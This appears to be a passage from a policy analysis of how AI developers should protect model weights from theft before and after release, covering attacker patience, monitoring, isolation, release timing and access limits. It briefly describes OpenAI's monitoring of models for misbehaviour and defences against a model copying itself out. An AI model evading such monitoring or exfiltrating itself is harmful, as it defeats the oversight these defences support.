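If *P* is 0.95 and *S* is 0.475, the thief should wait up to seven months for the better model. If *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, the thief should wait at most one month. If *P* is 0.95 and *S* is 0.9, the thief should steal the released model now and try for the next one later.

A thief who knows the release schedule will therefore often save a good method of breaking in for the period before a release, which is a reason to concentrate the measures against copying in that period. For the same reason, a developer learns little about its security from seeing no attacks after release. Axelrod and Iliev warned against judging one's own weaknesses by what happens while the stakes are low, since an attacker may be saving a method for later.

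Better tools for finding flaws may make attackers less patient. In 2014 Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that independent researchers rediscovered only 3% to 5% of serious browser flaws within three years, so an unused flaw kept nearly all its value. They expected more searching to lower Persistence, the chance that an unused flaw stays usable, and so to bring attacks forward. A developer that uses a model like Claude Mythos Preview on its own systems will remove some of the flaws that thieves were saving. Thieves who still have usable flaws would then have more reason to attack immediately, even if only a released model is available to steal.

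### Measures that can follow a model

The budget calculation also assumes that a developer can shift security effort between models from week to week, which is true of only some measures.

| Measure | Can it follow the newest model? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Access lists | Yes, within a day | Routes to the model that nobody has listed |
| Approval for copying | Yes | Reviewers' time |
| Storage in a stricter place | Yes, if that place exists | Forgotten copies elsewhere |
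| Monitoring | Mostly | Computing power, and systems that keep no records |
| Isolated working environments | Slowly | Engineers have to move each job |
| Staff vetting | No | The same people work on many models |
| Network design | No | All the models in a network depend on it |
| Secure chips and buildings | No | Months or years of construction |

OpenAI's monitoring follows its models in this way. Automatic detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI's security, safety and research teams have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI required this for training and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it extended the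 requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The system watches for misbehaving models, but data theft is among the things it looks for.

A developer can shift attention only to places it already watches. Anthropic's monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use on sensitive clusters, according to rud.is (2026).

Moving existing work into isolation takes longer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It restored a limited route fairly quickly, then examined the other jobs one at a time. Many Astra jobs were still waiting in mid-August.

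Buildings and hardware take longer still. TIME's *Exclusive Report* described a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Edouard Harris, a co-author of the study, feared that the industry could end up with dozens of data centres that nobody can upgrade to the necessary security level. Many of the components have waiting lists of several years. Gladstone has a commercial interest in this subject, but the waiting lists don't depend on its opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a more hopeful assessment, that companies could make some improvements relatively quickly if they coordinated.

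Buying secure chips is also not enough to protect model weights. *AI Security Priorities* warned that even the most advanced trusted execution environments rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A developer cannot fix such a flaw one model at a time.

The case for concentrating effort on one model is also strongest for fixed measures, because they may improve security in steps instead of repeatedly halving the risk. A control that stops criminals may not delay an intelligence service at all. Suppose protecting a model from a particular state takes five units of effort a week, and four units achieve nothing. A developer with six units that gives three to each model protects neither. If it gives five to the unreleased model, it protects the more valuable one. With ten units it could protect both. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just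 below SL3, so against states they may well be in the same position as the developer with six units.

Such a developer should build one strongly protected environment and pass each new model through it. Because pre-release windows overlap, the environment would rarely stand empty. A released model could not use it, since customers need a connection, but an unreleased one could stay inside for most of its training and testing. This approach also fits the advice in *Closing the AI Security Gap* to try stronger measures on internal models first, as the developer would learn how to run such an environment before it had to protect everything that way.

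### Equal, capability-based or declining protection

If a developer protects every model equally, nobody has to judge when a model stops needing special protection. An equal split is close to the best one when there are only an unreleased model and the current product to protect, but it becomes wasteful when the developer keeps many old models. Suppose the developer has 12 units to divide among an unreleased model worth 3, a current product worth 1 and eight old models worth 0.05 each. An equal split gives an expected loss of 1.92. The best split gives the unreleased model 6.1 units, the current product 4.5 and each old model less than 0.2, which reduces the expected loss to 0.44.

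Protection by capability means securing a model according to what it can do, regardless of its release date. This gives sensible results in cases where a rule based on release works badly. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they need the same protection, even though one is on general sale. Model 2 and GPT-6.1 Astra need protection although neither has a launch date. Delaney and colleagues point to a similar principle in the commitments that 16 AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, which call for assessing risks throughout a model's life.

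This approach has two weaknesses. Tests lag behind training, and strict protection achieves little when a capable model has a free equivalent. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed". *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomed this but noted that the rule misses internal models that nobody tests and those that pose more risk than a High model without clearly reaching Critical.

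A third approach is to relax protection as a model ages. Under the steady-progress formula, a model's value to a thief depends on the square of its remaining lead, so halving the lead lowers the ideal security effort by two units. The table assumes a three-month window and that open-weight models catch up four months after release.

| Time | Lead left | Value to a thief | Ideal extra effort, compared with a one-month lead |
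|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 7 months | 24.5 | 5.6 units |
| Release day | 4 months | 8 | 4 units |
| Two months after release | 2 months | 2 | 2 units |
| Three months after release | 1 month | 0.5 | None |

The ideal security effort falls by 1.6 units in the three months before release and by another four in the three months after it, with no sudden drop on release day. A developer that cut protection at launch would do so while the model still needed most of it.

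Relaxing security as a model ages is risky because a patient intruder can wait until protections weaken, and a model that trails in general ability may still lead in a dangerous skill. The developer also saves money by deciding that a model needs less protection, so it shouldn't make that decision alone. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers less discretion, because its security duty normally lasts until they publish or delete the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this duty as continuous and based on risk, with independent tests, simulated attacks and defences against a model copying itself to outside computers.

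### Release timing as a security choice

A developer could also shrink the window by releasing sooner. If the weekly chance of theft is constant, the value at risk over the whole window is proportional to

((*L* + *w*)³ − *L*³) / 6

where *L* is the number of months that open-weight models need to catch up after release, and *w* is the length of the window in months. With a four-month lag, a three-month window puts 46.5 at risk and a one-month window only 10.2. That is a reduction of 78%, more than two extra units of protection a week would achieve.

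But the formula assumes that open-weight models catch up four months after release, whenever that is. If their developers follow their own timetable, releasing two months earlier does not shorten a thief's lead, and two months of that lead now fall after the release, when the weights are at more sites. An earlier release probably does help other developers catch up sooner, because they can distil a model once it is on sale, but by less than the full two months. Releasing earlier helps most clearly against thieves who would be content with a customer's access, because they have no reason to steal the model once it is released.

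Earlier release also leaves a developer less time to test its safeguards and takes away the head start that a limited release gives defenders. Developers have to weigh the security benefit against the harm that customers could do with an unfinished model. Few would think it wise to sell a model with strong hacking abilities early for weight security alone.

By the same formula, extending the window from three months to four raises the value at risk from 46.5 to 74.7, or by 61%. Spending an extra month on better weight protection is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of theft over the whole window by at least 38%. OpenAI had good safety reasons for delaying Astra, but the delay also gave thieves more weeks to steal a model that nobody could buy. A developer that had its protection ready before training would not have to decide whether to delay release to improve it.

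### Fewer people with access

A developer can reduce the number of people able to copy a model's weights without building anything, and can change the limit from one day to the next. Halving the number roughly halves the risk from insiders, so it counts as one unit of effort against them. RAND's example for SL3 allowed 20 people to copy weights. A developer that cut this to five for its newest model would gain two units. The cut would also leave outsiders fewer logins to steal, but it wouldn't stop someone who breaks in through a software flaw or walks out with a disk.

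It also matters whether staff accept such limits. *Closing the AI Security Gap* urges companies to survey their employees before tightening security, and regularly afterwards, because a strict design that people refuse to work under will not last. It also suggests flexible working arrangements and counselling for security and safety teams. Applying the limits only to the newest model would affect fewer people at a time, but these would often be the researchers the company most needs to keep.

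### What researchers, testers and defenders give up

| Approach | Research speed | Safety testing | Defenders with early access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating on the window | Slows work on the newest model | Limits testers when they know least about the model | Fewer partners, or later access |
| Equal protection | Slows work on harmless models too | Makes old models as hard to study as new ones | No special cost |
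| Protection by capability | Stops jobs whenever a model moves up a level | Gives test results more influence, and more pressure to soften them | Strict vetting for the most useful models |
| Protection that declines with age | Slows the newest work, then eases | Makes old models easier to study | Strictest rules for the earliest partners |
| Earlier release | Little cost | Less time for tests | Lose their head start over attackers |
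| Fewer people with access | Excludes some researchers | Rare faults take longer to appear | Little cost if partners only send requests |

The delays OpenAI accepted to secure its work on Astra give some idea of how much such rules slow research. Applying them to every model would delay research more, and applying them only in the final weeks before a launch would force a developer to stop and restart its projects several times a year.

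If the developer moves safety testing to the new environments first, as OpenAI did, the restrictions can disrupt it less than other work. They would still affect researchers who need full access to the weights more than testers who only send prompts.

Defenders could lose the most if developers concentrate security effort broadly on unreleased models, because early access helps defenders before public release. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work at launch. Those safeguards limit what the model will do for its users and have little to do with how its weights are stored. A partner looking for flaws in its own software only needs to send requests. A developer can therefore keep the weights on a few machines that few people can access and still let hundreds of defenders use the model, provided that it checks each key, caps usage and monitors traffic.
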